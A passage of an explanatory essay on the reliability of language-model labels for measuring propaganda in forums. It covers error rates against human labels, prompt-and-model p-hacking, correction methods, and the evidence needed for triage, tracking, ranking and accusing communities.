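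When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed no significant difference 32% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. The smallest models did worse. Some of these errors are less serious because slightly different labels can easily move a borderline result across the significance threshold. Errors were most common in such cases, but they also occurred when the result from human labels was clear.

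High accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some models with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Tasks about ideology and framing, which are closer to propaganda than most of the others, had some of the highest error rates, above 65% for some models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, though the gains from using larger models were already shrinking.

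Baumann and colleagues also tested what a dishonest researcher could find by trying every model and several wordings of the prompt. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, and reversed the difference for 68% of those where there was one. They recommend choosing the models and prompts before seeing any results and reporting the outcome for all of them.

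Their results for corrections are less encouraging than those of Egami and colleagues. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false differences, but it also missed many more real ones than uncorrected labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used a language model. In both studies, uncorrected labels were unreliable. How much a language model adds to the human labels depends on how accurate it is, as the two forums show.

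### How much evidence each use needs

Using a detector to sort texts for people to read requires the least evidence. The detector only has to rank propaganda higher than chance would, and a false flag wastes some of a reader's time. In the debate forum, about one in six flagged posts would be propaganda, compared with one in twenty posts overall. A few hundred labelled posts are enough to check this, including some unflagged ones to see what readers would miss.

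Researchers who track one community over time need a new labelled sample for each period they want to compare, especially around elections and other major events. If the community's users and subjects stay much the same, the classifier's error rates probably do too, and the score will move in the right direction when the amount of propaganda changes. But the mix of posts can change quickly. If an election raised the share of opinion in the news forum from 12.5% to 50%, the flagged share would rise from 8.75% to 17.3% with no change in the share of propaganda.

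Ranking communities requires a labelled sample from each, matched comparisons, and confidence intervals that take users into account. Seven communities form 21 pairs, so testing every pair at the 5% significance level would show about one difference by chance, even if all seven had the same share of propaganda. Neighbours in the ranking will often be too close to separate and are better reported as tied.

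Classifier scores alone can't justify accusing a community of spreading propaganda. Even if we knew exactly what share of its posts were propaganda, we wouldn't know who was responsible, since a handful of users may have written all of it. An accuser would have to read the posts, identify the accounts behind them, and show planning or deception, such as fake accounts or hidden funding. Quoting flagged posts without reading them would be reckless, because about 83 of every 100 flagged posts in the debate forum are not propaganda.
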